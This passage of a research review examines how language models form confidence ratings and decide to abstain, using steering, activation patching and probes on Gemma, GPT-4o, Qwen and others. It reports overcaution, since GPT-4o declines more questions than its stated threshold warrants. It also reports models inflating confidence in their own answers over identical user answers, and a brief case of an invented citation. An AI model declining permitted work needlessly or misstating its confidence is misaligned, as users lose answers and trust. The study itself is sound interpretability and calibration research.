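A more serious difficulty is that their measure of confidence includes the probability of declining. Gemma gives its most probable reply, so it declines exactly when option 5 is more probable than each of the other four. Shifting probability from option 5 to the best answer is therefore nearly the same as reducing abstention, so it is unsurprising that this shift accounts for most of the effect. The steering direction has the same weakness. Gemma gave option 5 an average probability of 0.27 on the low-margin questions and 0.12 on the high-margin ones, so the direction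 may partly just push Gemma towards or away from the number 5. The researchers built the direction with option 5 present because they wanted to capture the confidence Gemma actually uses when it decides. That is reasonable, but it makes confidence hard to distinguish from a tendency to choose option 5.

Kumaran's follow-up avoids much of this problem. He took the steering direction from Gemma 4 31B's activity immediately after it had answered, when nothing in the prompt had mentioned withdrawing the answer. He calculated the direction by subtracting the average activity for the 100 answers with the lowest verbal confidence from the average for the 100 with the highest. He built a second direction from token probabilities in the same way, and removed the part they shared from the first. Steering Gemma 4 towards low verbal confidence still made it withdraw more answers. Steering it the opposite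 way had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 withdrew only about 15% of its answers without steering.

The part of the token-probability direction not shared with verbal confidence also changed how often the model abstained. This is better evidence that confidence affects abstention, and it suggests that more than one kind of confidence does. However, this result comes from 200 test questions in a single model. In Gemma 3, the two directions were so similar that Kumaran did not try to separate their effects.

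### Telling the model what threshold to use

In the last round of the original study, the prompt stated the confidence threshold, T, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The prompt told the model to estimate silently, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be correct, then give the answer if the estimate was above T and reply "5" if it was below. A reply of "5" now meant a request for advice from an all-knowing model.

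A model that followed this instruction exactly would be undecided only when T equalled its confidence. GPT-4o did decline more often as T rose, and the instructed threshold and its first-round confidence had about equal influence on what it did. But it did not weigh the two as the prompt asked. With both measured in percentage points, the instructed threshold at which it declined half the time was roughly:

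point of indifference = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was about 46%. So when the prompt told it to answer if it was more than 50% sure, it declined slightly more than half of the questions on which its measured confidence was 80%. The threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain fell to about 10% at 60% confidence, and was only 82% at 100% confidence. GPT-4o was too cautious throughout the range, especially when its confidence was low.

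The four models differed a good deal, both in how often they declined when nobody stated a threshold and in how they applied one:

| Model | Questions declined, no stated threshold | Confidence at which it declined half the time | Instructed threshold at which it declined half the time, at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |
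| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 67% |

DeepSeek came close to following the instruction. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues think the other models probably departed from it because they give different weights to mistakes and unnecessary abstentions. They suggest GPT-4o acts as if a mistake is worse than an unnecessary abstention. The prompt may have encouraged this caution, because it offered the advice of an all-knowing model without stating any penalty for using it, so even a fairly confident model had a reason to abstain. The comparison also depends on how the researchers measured confidence. If GPT-4o's internal estimate was lower than its corrected token probability, it may have followed the instruction more closely than it appears to have done.

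With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. Choosing a prompt because the threshold works in it largely guarantees that the threshold will work in the experiment, so the result is poor evidence that Gemma follows stated thresholds in general. Choosing the prompt this way did not build in an effect of confidence, but confidence still had a small one. Adding confidence as a predictor alongside the threshold raised pseudo-R² from 0.342 to 0.368 in Gemma, compared with 0.105 to 0.241 in GPT-4o.

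Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also conclude that a stated threshold changes the decision rule and leaves the model's confidence essentially unchanged. Their main evidence is that first-round confidence still predicted abstention at every threshold. But they measured that confidence before the model had seen any threshold, so the instruction could not have affected it. Confidence measured during the last round did change with the instruction. Some of that change is arithmetic, because the options' probabilities sum to 1 and the others must fall when option 5 becomes more probable. Either way, the experiment can't show that the two stages are independent.

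*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence? (2026)* gives less support to the idea that models apply a threshold well. Its prompts stated a penalty for wrong answers instead of a threshold, and the penalty rose until the best policy was to decline most questions. Even then, the models answered almost all of the questions, which ranged from school arithmetic to problems at the limit of expert knowledge. Their choices matched the best policy well for penalties up to 5, but the agreement broke down abruptly at 10 and above.

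The two results are compatible if models can use a threshold they are given but are bad at working one out from the stakes. The models that Servajean and Servajean tested shifted their thresholds in the right direction when warned of a high risk, but that is a much weaker requirement than choosing the best policy at each level of penalty.

### Why verbal confidence predicts abstention despite poor accuracy

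So far, the rule has used token probability as its measure of confidence. After the first round, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probability. Yet adding the ratings to token probability improved predictions of abstention in all four models, with and without a stated threshold, although the improvement was negligible for DeepSeek with a stated threshold.

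Gemma 3 27B's confidence ratings barely distinguished its correct answers from its incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.533, where chance is 0.5. Yet they predicted which questions it would decline somewhat better than token probability did. The pseudo-R² was 0.175 for the ratings and 0.143 for token probability when both fits included difficulty and wording.

An estimate that causes abstentions can predict them without being accurate. For example, a familiar name might raise a model's estimate of its own accuracy without making its answer more likely to be right. The model would then rate its accuracy high on a question about a famous scientist and answer, but rate it low on a question about an obscure scientist and abstain. These ratings would predict every abstention but be useless for finding mistakes. Claude invented a paper by Andrej Karpathy because his name was familiar, which could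 be an example of this effect.

This result is somewhat hard to explain as a direct readout of memory. If a single retrieval signal determined both the answer and the abstention, the ratings should add little once token probability is known. Token probability is an imperfect measure of that signal, and its correlation with the ratings was only 0.32 to 0.43, so the ratings might capture part of the signal that token probability misses. But that part should also help predict which answers are right, and in Kumaran's follow-up, the part of the ratings unrelated to token probability did not.

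A weaker form of learned manner is still possible, in which training makes a model act sure about some subjects and unsure about others. It would then give higher ratings and abstain less on the subjects it acts sure about. If the question alone triggered this manner, the decision should be largely predictable as soon as the question ends. Kumaran tested this in Gemma 4 with probes that predicted whether the model would later withdraw its answer. Their AUROC was 0.68 at the end of the question and 0.94 just after the answer, before the model was asked whether to withdraw it. Most of the decision therefore seems to depend on how the model answers, which the subject or wording of the question can't easily explain.

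Self-assessment fits more easily, because an estimate based on several cues could guide both the rating and the decision to abstain while correlating only weakly with accuracy. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues favour this kind of account, in which evidence for the answer and a separate evaluation both influence the decision. They say their results are consistent with a second-order process but don't establish one.

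They also suggest that models can detect their own errors using information beyond their output probabilities, but their probe gives little support for this. They trained it on Gemma 3's activity just before the answer to predict whether the answer would be right, and it reached an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as token probability (0.62). The information it captured beyond the two measures of confidence predicted abstention barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51. Gemma therefore appears to decline because its confidence is low, even when that low confidence is mistaken, rather than because it has separate knowledge that its answer is wrong.

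A different probe might have found more. Gekhman and colleagues detected right answers that a model almost never gave, but they scored proposed answers after the model had read them and compared candidates for the same question. The probe in Gemma 3 had a harder task because it scored an answer that the model had not yet written and compared it with answers to other questions.

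## How a model produces a confidence rating

Gemma's ratings predicted which questions it would decline but barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues investigated where such ratings come from. They asked whether the model computes its confidence from the question and answer only when a rating is requested, or evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result, and retrieves it if a rating is needed. They also asked whether the rating reflects only the answer's token probabilities or draws on a fuller evaluation.

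### From the answer to the rating

Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B, which answered 77.4% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. Each prompt contained a question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a line break. Next came instructions to choose one of the ten confidence labels used in the abstention experiments, then a colon, after which the model wrote its label. At the line break, Gemma had processed the question and answer but not the request for a rating, because a transformer can't use later tokens. Any information about confidence found there therefore could not be a response to that request.

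The researchers first looked for Gemma's confidence by steering its activations. They derived the steering direction from 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance", all of them correct. Adding this direction at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break. This order suggests that the confidence forms at or before the line break and reaches the colon about ten layers later.

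In the patching experiment, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues took 200 answers that Gemma had rated highly and erased each one by replacing its tokens with an average from 100 other prompts. Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest label. Restoring the original activity at the line break, at layer 25 only, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none. The researchers expected the recovery to be partial because the erased answer still affected every other position. Ablating the line break also only partly disrupted the ratings.

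The researchers tested whether the line break holds a judgement of the answer or only a copy that the model judges later. They moved the activity at the line break from one question (the donor) to another (the recipient). Suppose Gemma is sure that Paris is the capital of France but doubts that a hare's nest is called a form. If the line break holds a judgement, moving its activity from the Paris question to the hare question should raise the rating of "A form", even though the prompt stays the same. Such swaps raised or lowered ratings towards the donor's confidence, most strongly at layer 26. The shifts were larger than those from donors whose confidence matched the recipient's, so they do not come only from inserting another question's activity.

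The stronger steering moved the model's internal states slightly outside their natural variation, although Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues report that their interventions kept them within it. On a scale where 1 means two states point in the same direction, the steered states scored 0.992 to 0.994 against the originals, while 90% of pairs of natural states scored between 0.998 and 1.000. However, equally large shifts at the next token did not change the ratings, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the steering's effect on them.

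To trace the route, the researchers blocked attention between chosen positions and counted how many ratings changed. They used the full prompt and a short one that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, with few words between the answer and the rating:

| Prompt | Connection blocked | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | From question and answer to final colon | about 10% |
| Short | From line break to final colon | about 21% |
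| Short | From answer to line break | about 20% |
| Full | From question and answer to final colon | about 10% |
| Full | From line break to all later tokens | 20% |
| Full | From last token of answer to all later tokens | 50% |
| Full | The same, but leaving the line break connected | 20% |
| Full | From whole answer to all later tokens | 70% |
| Full | The same, but leaving the line break connected | 40% |

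Cutting the colon off from the question and answer had no real effect: it changed about 10% of ratings, as did blocking an irrelevant connection. The model evidently doesn't evaluate the answer from scratch at the colon. In the short prompt, information passed from the answer to the line break mainly in layers 22 to 28, and from there to the colon in layers 30 to 36. Cutting this second link changed about 21% of ratings, only 11 percentage points more than blocking the irrelevant connection. In the full prompt, cutting the same link had no effect, probably because the information could take other routes through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions.

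In the last rows of the table, 70% of ratings changed when all later tokens were cut off from the answer, compared with 40% when only the line break stayed connected to it. The remaining changes suggest that some of the tokens after the line break, which include the request for a rating, also take information directly from the answer. Gemma may therefore compute part of its rating after the request. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues accept that stored confidence is the dominant route in their experiments but not the only one.

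They also describe the stored judgement as automatic, which is slightly too strong. The prompt began with a statement that Gemma would see an answer it had given before, and this could itself have led Gemma to judge the answer. They kept the wording fixed within each format, so it is unclear whether the same confidence forms in ordinary conversation. The pattern did recur with ratings from 0 to 100, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B.

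### What the stored signal contains

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues summarised each answer's token probabilities in six ways: their average, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these explained only 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, which suggests that the ratings do not simply restate token probabilities. A linear probe at the line break explained a further 38%.

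The 38% is a large share, given how much the ratings vary between prompts. When Gemma rated the same answers under a prompt that put the instructions first, those ratings explained just 40% of the variance in the later ratings. The 38% may also be an underestimate. In another comparison, which tuned the probe differently, activity at the line break explained about 75% of the variance, and activity just before the answer explained about 20%.

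Despite this richer signal, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. The probe predicted Gemma's rating of its answer, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the ratings were well founded. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues think the extra information is an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. It could also include the familiarity of the subject or a habit of rating some kinds of question highly, and their experiments don't separate these possibilities.

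### Before and after the answer

Steering, patching and ablating Gemma's activity just before its answer all left its confidence ratings unchanged. Under a first-order theory, the ratings should have changed, because confidence would come from the activity that produces the answer's first token. The result also seems to conflict with the multiple-choice experiments in the previous section, where steering Gemma just before it chose changed how often it abstained.

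The results probably differ because the model had different things to evaluate. In the multiple-choice questions, Gemma had already read all the possible answers, so it could judge them before choosing one. Its decision whether to decline was also the next thing it had to write. When an open question asks what a hare's nest is called, Gemma can't judge the answer "A form" until it has written it. The earlier results support this explanation, since the signal that predicted abstention grew stronger as Gemma read the options. The options also remained in the prompt when Kumaran, Daw and colleagues asked for ratings, so even there the model could compare its answer with the alternatives. To test the explanation directly, researchers could steer Gemma just before it answers an open question and also let it decline.

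Steering before the answer had no effect, but this is limited evidence against a direct readout. The answer was already in the prompt, so steering could not change it, and the experiment tested only whether later tokens take their confidence from that position. Gemma might retrieve the fact again when it reads "A form", and the strength of this second retrieval could determine the rating. The rating would then still track the strength of Gemma's memory, but token probabilities don't measure this second retrieval.

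### Ratings that hardly depend on the answer

In some smaller models, the answer a model gives seems to have little effect on its confidence rating. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, sampled up to 30 answers to each TriviaQA question from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, then had each model rate its confidence in its answers. For every pair of answers to the same question, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the probabilities the model gave to the possible ratings. The divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap. The values clustered near 0, with a long tail of higher values. The same pattern appeared on multiple-choice questions.

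Seo and colleagues use the term "answer-independence" for a model's failure to take its own answer into account when it rates its confidence. A model that gives "A form" and "A burrow" the same high rating may be responding to the question or giving high ratings by default. Either way, the rating can't help anyone choose between the two answers. When the researchers replaced the answer with meaningless padding, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B still mostly gave high ratings.

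Gemma 3 27B did the opposite when Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues erased its answers. The methods differ in that an average of other answers may look like a nonsensical answer, while padding looks like a gap. But Gemma 3's confidence also varies strongly with the content of intact answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave it 1,929 questions with wrong answers written by GPT-4o. Its average confidence was 0.31 for plausible answers, 0.12 for related but clearly wrong ones and 0.06 for unrelated ones.

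Answer-independence is therefore probably a weakness of particular models, not a general property of ratings. It is also consistent with the smaller models' uninformative ratings, which had an AUROC on TriviaQA of 0.53 for Gemma 2 and 0.56 for Llama, compared with 0.71 for Gemma 3.

Seo and colleagues then trained the models to take the answer into account. For each question a model had answered correctly, they paired the right answer with a wrong one the model had also produced. They rewarded high ratings for right answers and low ratings for wrong ones. With about 1,000 examples, Gemma 2's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.77 on TriviaQA and from 0.50 to 0.66 on MMLU, a set of exam questions it had not trained on. Its accuracy hardly changed. After the same kind of training, Llama and Mistral gave much lower ratings when padding replaced the answer.

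Gemma 2 can't have learned the answers to exam questions from so little training on trivia. The information was probably in the model already but not reflected in its ratings. But the right answer in each training pair was also the one the model gave most readily, so it may have learned to rate answers by how readily it would produce them. Seo and colleagues argue that answer-independence is a primary cause of overconfidence. A rival method, ConfTuner, trains ratings to match correctness without contrasting two answers, and raised Gemma 2's AUROC further, to 0.83 and 0.76. This result weakens their argument somewhat, unless ConfTuner also makes ratings depend on the answer.

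Even when a rating depends on the answer, it may not depend on whether the answer is right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model's confidence followed the answer it had committed to but was largely insensitive to the facts. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers presented as coming from a user.

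The same work had models rate all four options of multiple-choice questions. Only one option can be right, so the ratings should total 100%. They totalled roughly 198% to 315% when the prompt presented the answers as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when it presented them as a user's. A model that rated every option 79%, regardless of its content, would reach about 315%.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* that models are suggestible. If a model doesn't know when Kang Ji-hwan was born and is asked how confident it is that he was born in 1980, it may take the year in the question as evidence. If so, leaving the answer out of the question could make ratings less inflated. Xu and colleagues asked for confidence in one prompt and the answer in another, and found that overconfidence fell and ratings followed the difficulty of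 the question more closely. But a rating given without an answer can only be about the question, so it can't reveal when the model has answered an easy question wrong.

### Ratings and written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing has much more text to base its rating on. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) studied this with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and 270 questions, about half of them factual. They controlled how long the model reasoned by cutting it off or inserting "Wait," to make it continue. On the factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning made its ratings much better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84), while accuracy only rose from 51% to 53%.

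Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no internal confidence to report, and that it has to write out the alternatives before its rating can summarise how varied they were. To test this, they gave its reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers DeepSeek had considered and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to give each one. GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty was low if, for example, it put 90% on Cambridge and 10% on London, and high if it divided the probability evenly. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this uncertainty separated DeepSeek's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own ratings.

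The two scores were about equally useful, but their rank correlation was 0.57, so they shared only about a third of their variation. DeepSeek's prompt also included an instruction to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned. In one published example, about the location of the Fitzwilliam Museum, it wrote that its confidence was high. GPT-4o-mini could pick up such remarks, which might themselves reflect an internal state. Without reasoning, the ratings still had an AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions, well above chance.

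All of a model's ratings come from its weights and the text in front of it, so there is no sharp line between reporting an internal state and inferring confidence from text. A more useful test is whether a reader with the same text but a different memory could reach the same rating. If the text contains only a question about what a hare's nest is called and the answer "A form", a reader who doesn't know the term can't tell whether the answer is right. A rating that separates right from wrong answers of this kind must draw on the model's own weights. But if the model has wavered for several pages between Cambridge and London as Charles Babbage's birthplace, a reader who doesn't know where he was born could still see that the answer is doubtful. The model's rating may then be an inference from the text, although a weak memory could well have caused the wavering.

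Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues used a probe to read confidence from inside Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing. When asked about the hare's nest, the model first described a shallow depression lined with grass and fur, then gave the answer "form". The probe could read the model's confidence more easily as the reasoning went on, and by the end of the reasoning it could do so about as well as at the line break after the final answer.

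Swapping activity at that line break still shifted Magistral's ratings, even though the visible reasoning stayed the same. Ablating the line break had no effect, presumably because the model could recover its confidence from the reasoning instead. An internal state therefore contributes to the rating even when there is plenty of text, but that state may be partly a summary of the text. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", so there was little variation to explain.

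### Noticing a mistake

If a model judges its answer separately from producing it, it should sometimes recognise that the answer is wrong. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions and rate its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again. Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers and rejected 32% of its wrong ones. It nearly always replaced the wrong answers it rejected, but only about a third of the replacements were right. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

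Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues argue that a first-order system could not rate its own answer as probably wrong. That is true when the model chooses between two answers, but not when the question is open. If the model gives "A form" a probability of 0.3 and every alternative less, its best answer is still probably wrong, and a first-order system could rate it that way.

The better evidence is that, among Gemma's wrong answers, average token probability was no better than chance at separating those it later rejected from those it confirmed (AUROC 0.48). Gemma's confidence ratings reached an AUROC of 0.74, and a linear probe at the line break, before the request to check the answer, reached 0.96. A classifier that used only the words and lengths of the questions and answers was close to chance at predicting Gemma's verdicts across all the questions.

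The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly Gemma favoured "yes" over "no", but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. This is good evidence that the verdict is largely settled by the time Gemma processes the line break, but not that Gemma has information about which answers are wrong that its verdict doesn't reflect.

Patching again supported a causal role for the line break, which was enough to support error detection but wasn't necessary for it. Erasing the answer cut Gemma's sensitivity to its mistakes (d′, where 0 means no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the line break at layer 30 brought sensitivity back to 0.89. But ablating the line break alone had almost no effect, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information. At layer 27, ablating that last token alone left a sensitivity of 0.82,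 and ablating both positions left 0.31.

Gemma accepted 31% of GPT-4o's plausible wrong answers, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to the same set of questions. Given the results on ownership, some of this gap is likely to reflect a bias towards its own work. But Gemma's own mistakes are, by definition, on questions it failed to answer, whereas it could answer most of the questions paired with GPT-4o's mistakes. A wrong answer such as "a burrow" is much easier to reject when the model can already recall the right one, "a form".

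Error detection might therefore be just another sign of the strength of Gemma's memory of the fact. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues asked Gemma each question 20 more times and counted the share of right answers, which is close to what memory strength means here. They then compared the direction that predicted this share with the direction that predicted Gemma's verdict. The two were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.007), and the researchers conclude that the signals are independent.

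Right angles are weak evidence in a space of 5,376 dimensions, where even two random directions are nearly perpendicular. Two probes can also weight the activity differently and still make similar predictions. The researchers found more persuasive evidence by predicting whether Gemma would change its answer. Using the share of right answers and Gemma's rating, verdict and token probability, they reached an AUROC of 0.919. Adding the probe at the line break raised this to 0.958. Gemma's judgement of a particular answer therefore seems to reflect more than how reliably it recalls the fact, though it may still depend on memory.

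## Whether stated confidence and likely correctness share an internal signal

In Gemma, the direction that predicted the model's judgment of an answer was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted how reliably it recalled the fact. Researchers have found similarly perpendicular directions in other models, and some conclude that a model has one internal signal for how likely it is to be right and a separate one for how confident it sounds. If so, stated confidence can't be a direct readout of memory. Overconfidence would then be a reporting fault that developers could fix without teaching the model new facts.

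### A direction for hedging

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for the internal activity that controls hedging words. They measured the doubt in an answer as one minus the probability a listener would give the claim after hearing it, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" scores higher than "Bournemouth". They prompted Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B to answer questions and to hedge when uncertain. The questions came from TriviaQA; NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google; and PopQA, a set of questions made from Wikidata entries. They used the much larger Llama 3.1 70B to score the doubt in each answer.

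Ji and colleagues recorded each model's activity at the last token of the question, before it began to answer. They computed a direction by averaging this activity over the questions the model answered most doubtfully and subtracting the average over those it answered most assertively. From the middle layers onwards, the three question sets gave very similar directions. Adding the direction to the activity made all three models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A direction found on TriviaQA also changed how much the models hedged on the other two sets.

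In one example, a model correctly named the Harlem River as the third river around Manhattan, along with the Hudson and the East. With a moderate push along the direction, it wrote that it was not certain about the third river, then named it anyway. With a push twice as strong, it wrote that it could not verify the name. The model's weights were the same each time, so the last disclaimer is not evidence that its memory was weak.

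Steering shows that the direction can change hedging, but not what moves a model along it in ordinary use. If memory strength does, a model should hedge more on questions where its repeated answers differ in meaning. Ji and colleagues measured that variation with semantic entropy, which had these correlations with hedging:

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
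| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The very low PopQA figures are probably partly an artefact of refusals. When a model refuses all ten times, its replies have the same meaning, so semantic entropy is zero even though the model is expressing maximum doubt. Llama 3.1 8B refused every time on 31% of PopQA questions but on only 1.4% of TriviaQA questions. TriviaQA is therefore the fairer test, and on it hedging and semantic entropy share between a fifth and a half of their variation.

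The true link could be even closer, because semantic entropy sometimes picks up variation unrelated to the fact in question. Ji and colleagues print several answers to a question about which horse won the 2013 Grand National. All of them correctly name Auroras Encore, but they differ on the jockey and the finishing time. The semantic entropy was 1.83 out of a maximum of 2.30, which indicates high uncertainty even though the model evidently held the fact.

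Ji and colleagues also tested whether a mismatch between hedging and semantic entropy predicts invented answers, meaning wrong answers that the model gave when it could have refused. Averaged over the nine combinations of small model and question set, semantic entropy and hedging each predicted invented answers with an AUROC of 0.67, and the two together reached 0.72. This gain is probably weaker evidence about memory than it seems. A refusal can't be an invented answer, so a score that predicts refusals will help even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. For all three models, the gain was largest on PopQA, where they also refused most. For Qwen, adding hedging to semantic entropy raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.75 on PopQA, but only from 0.72 to 0.75 on TriviaQA.

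### Perpendicular directions and separate signals

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the numerical confidence stated by Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B with the models' accuracy on mathematics problems, exam questions, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. In one prompt, they asked the model only for an answer, and in a separate prompt, only to rate its confidence that it could answer correctly. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and calculated the share that were correct. For factual questions, this share is close to what this report means by memory strength. They then trained one linear probe to predict the share and another to predict the stated confidence.

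In the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation on new questions and the confidence probe explained 85%. Each probe is a list of weights, one for every number in the residual stream, and the cosine similarity between the two lists was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about when it is likely to be wrong but does not use it when stating its confidence.

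The right angle alone doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose a data set describes people by the lengths of their left and right feet. A probe that reads only the left foot has the weights (1, 0), and one that reads only the right foot has the weights (0, 1). These weights are exactly perpendicular, yet the two readings nearly always agree. For any two lists of weights, a and b:

correlation of readings = aᵀΣb ÷ √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

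Σ is a table of covariances, which record how the underlying numbers vary together. If the two foot lengths each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the readings also have a correlation of 0.8, even though the cosine similarity of the weights is 0. Cosine similarity reliably indicates the correlation only when the underlying numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The numbers in Qwen's residual stream don't meet this condition. There are thousands of them, but 200 combinations captured more than 96% of their variation.

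The result also depends on how the researcher finds the directions. One common method puts the confidence and accuracy directions at a right angle. When Miao and Ungar instead subtracted average activity in the same model, much as Ji and colleagues did, the directions were modestly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26 for ratings given without answering.

Miao and Ungar address part of this objection with a better test. They took the five directions that best predicted accuracy and the five that best predicted confidence, then found the combination of each set that correlated most strongly with the other. The highest correlation in any layer was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. They also removed ten accuracy directions from the activity, and the confidence probe kept at least 96% of its predictive power. Removing ten confidence directions reduced the accuracy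 probe's predictive power by up to 28%.

This suggests that the two signals are largely separate in this model, and it is much better evidence for that than the right angle. The test may still understate the link between them. Its accuracy directions explained only about 17–28% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 55% for the main probe, and noise in a measurement lowers its correlation with other measurements.

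Larger models show a similar pattern for a related pair of signals. Kumaran trained one probe on Gemma 4 31B to predict whether an answer was right and another to predict whether the model would keep it. The cosine similarity of the probes' weights was −0.01. He also plotted the answers by both probes' readings, which is more informative because it compares the readings directly. Answers that Gemma later kept were clearly separate from those it withdrew, but right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, and all four combinations occurred about as often as expected by chance. Gemma 3 27B showed the same broad pattern. The overlap suggests that there was little correctness signal for the probe to detect, so the plot is weak evidence that the model has a good internal signal of correctness and ignores it.

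Even a probe that predicts correctness may partly measure which answer the model currently favours. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a truthfulness probe that researchers trained on the first turn of conversations with Qwen 2.5 7B and then applied unchanged to later turns. On those turns, its readings moved with the answer the model kept.

### What the confidence direction controls

Miao and Ungar also steered the models' stated confidence. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence was 48% without steering, 18% with a push towards low confidence and 88% with an equal push towards high confidence. A direction built only from mathematics problems also changed confidence on trivia. Qwen's average moved less, between 46% and 68%. As with hedging, one direction seems to control how confident the model sounds on quite different subjects.

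This direction is so general partly because of how they built it. They gave the model each question with 11 different prompts, most of which included instructions about how confident to be. One included an instruction to assume that it was likely wrong and to stay below 20 for most problems, while another included an instruction not to underestimate itself. For each question, they then subtracted the model's internal activity when it gave low ratings from its activity when it gave high ratings. The strength of the model's memory of the answer is the same in both cases, so its effect mostly cancels out. The remaining difference could largely be the model's response to instructions about how confident to sound. Such a direction should carry little information about accuracy, even if the model's ratings depend on its memory when it has no such instructions.

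### Rating and solving together

With a third prompt, the model rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same reply. The two directions then partly opposed each other, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63, compared with up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect. They suggest that solving a hard problem produces strong internal activity, which wrongly raises the model's stated confidence.

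Their procedure doesn't fit this explanation very well. The joint prompt told the model to state its confidence before solving the problem, and the researchers recorded its activity at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything, so written reasoning could not have disturbed the rating. The upcoming task of solving the problem might have changed the activity, but so might the different wording, since the confidence-only prompt ended with "Confidence:" and the joint prompt ended with instructions for formatting the answer. The two extreme figures also come from different layers, +0.26 from layer 21 and −0.63 from layer 15.

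A negative cosine similarity means that the change in activity from low to high confidence resembles the change from high to low accuracy. It doesn't follow that the model gave higher confidence ratings to the problems it got wrong. Correlating the ratings with accuracy for each prompt would test this.

Experiments by Xu and colleagues give some independent support for asking the two questions separately, since doing so reduced overconfidence. In Miao and Ungar's own steering experiments, changing the model's confidence also made its answers less accurate when it gave both in one reply, but not when it solved the problem in a separate run. Podolak and Verma found that DeepSeek's confidence ratings improved when it reasoned first. DeepSeek rated its answer with the reasoning already in its context, so this result doesn't contradict the contamination effect as Miao and Ungar measured it.

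### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues looked for the attention heads and MLPs behind inflated ratings in *Wired for Overconfidence*. They used the chat versions of Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. If the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one in the prompt and had the model rate it again. They measured how far the model leaned towards a high rating just before it wrote the number:

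lean = average score of six high ratings (70 to 99) − average score of six low ratings (0 to 30)

They then selected the cases in which replacing the wrong answer with the correct one sharply reduced this lean, and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference. In Qwen, about 3,000 of roughly 528,000 connections were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect. Removing the top 3,000 connections cut the lean by 74–79% across the two models. Most of the important parts were in the middle and later layers, and eight of Qwen's ten most important parts on PopQA were also in its top ten on the other two question sets.

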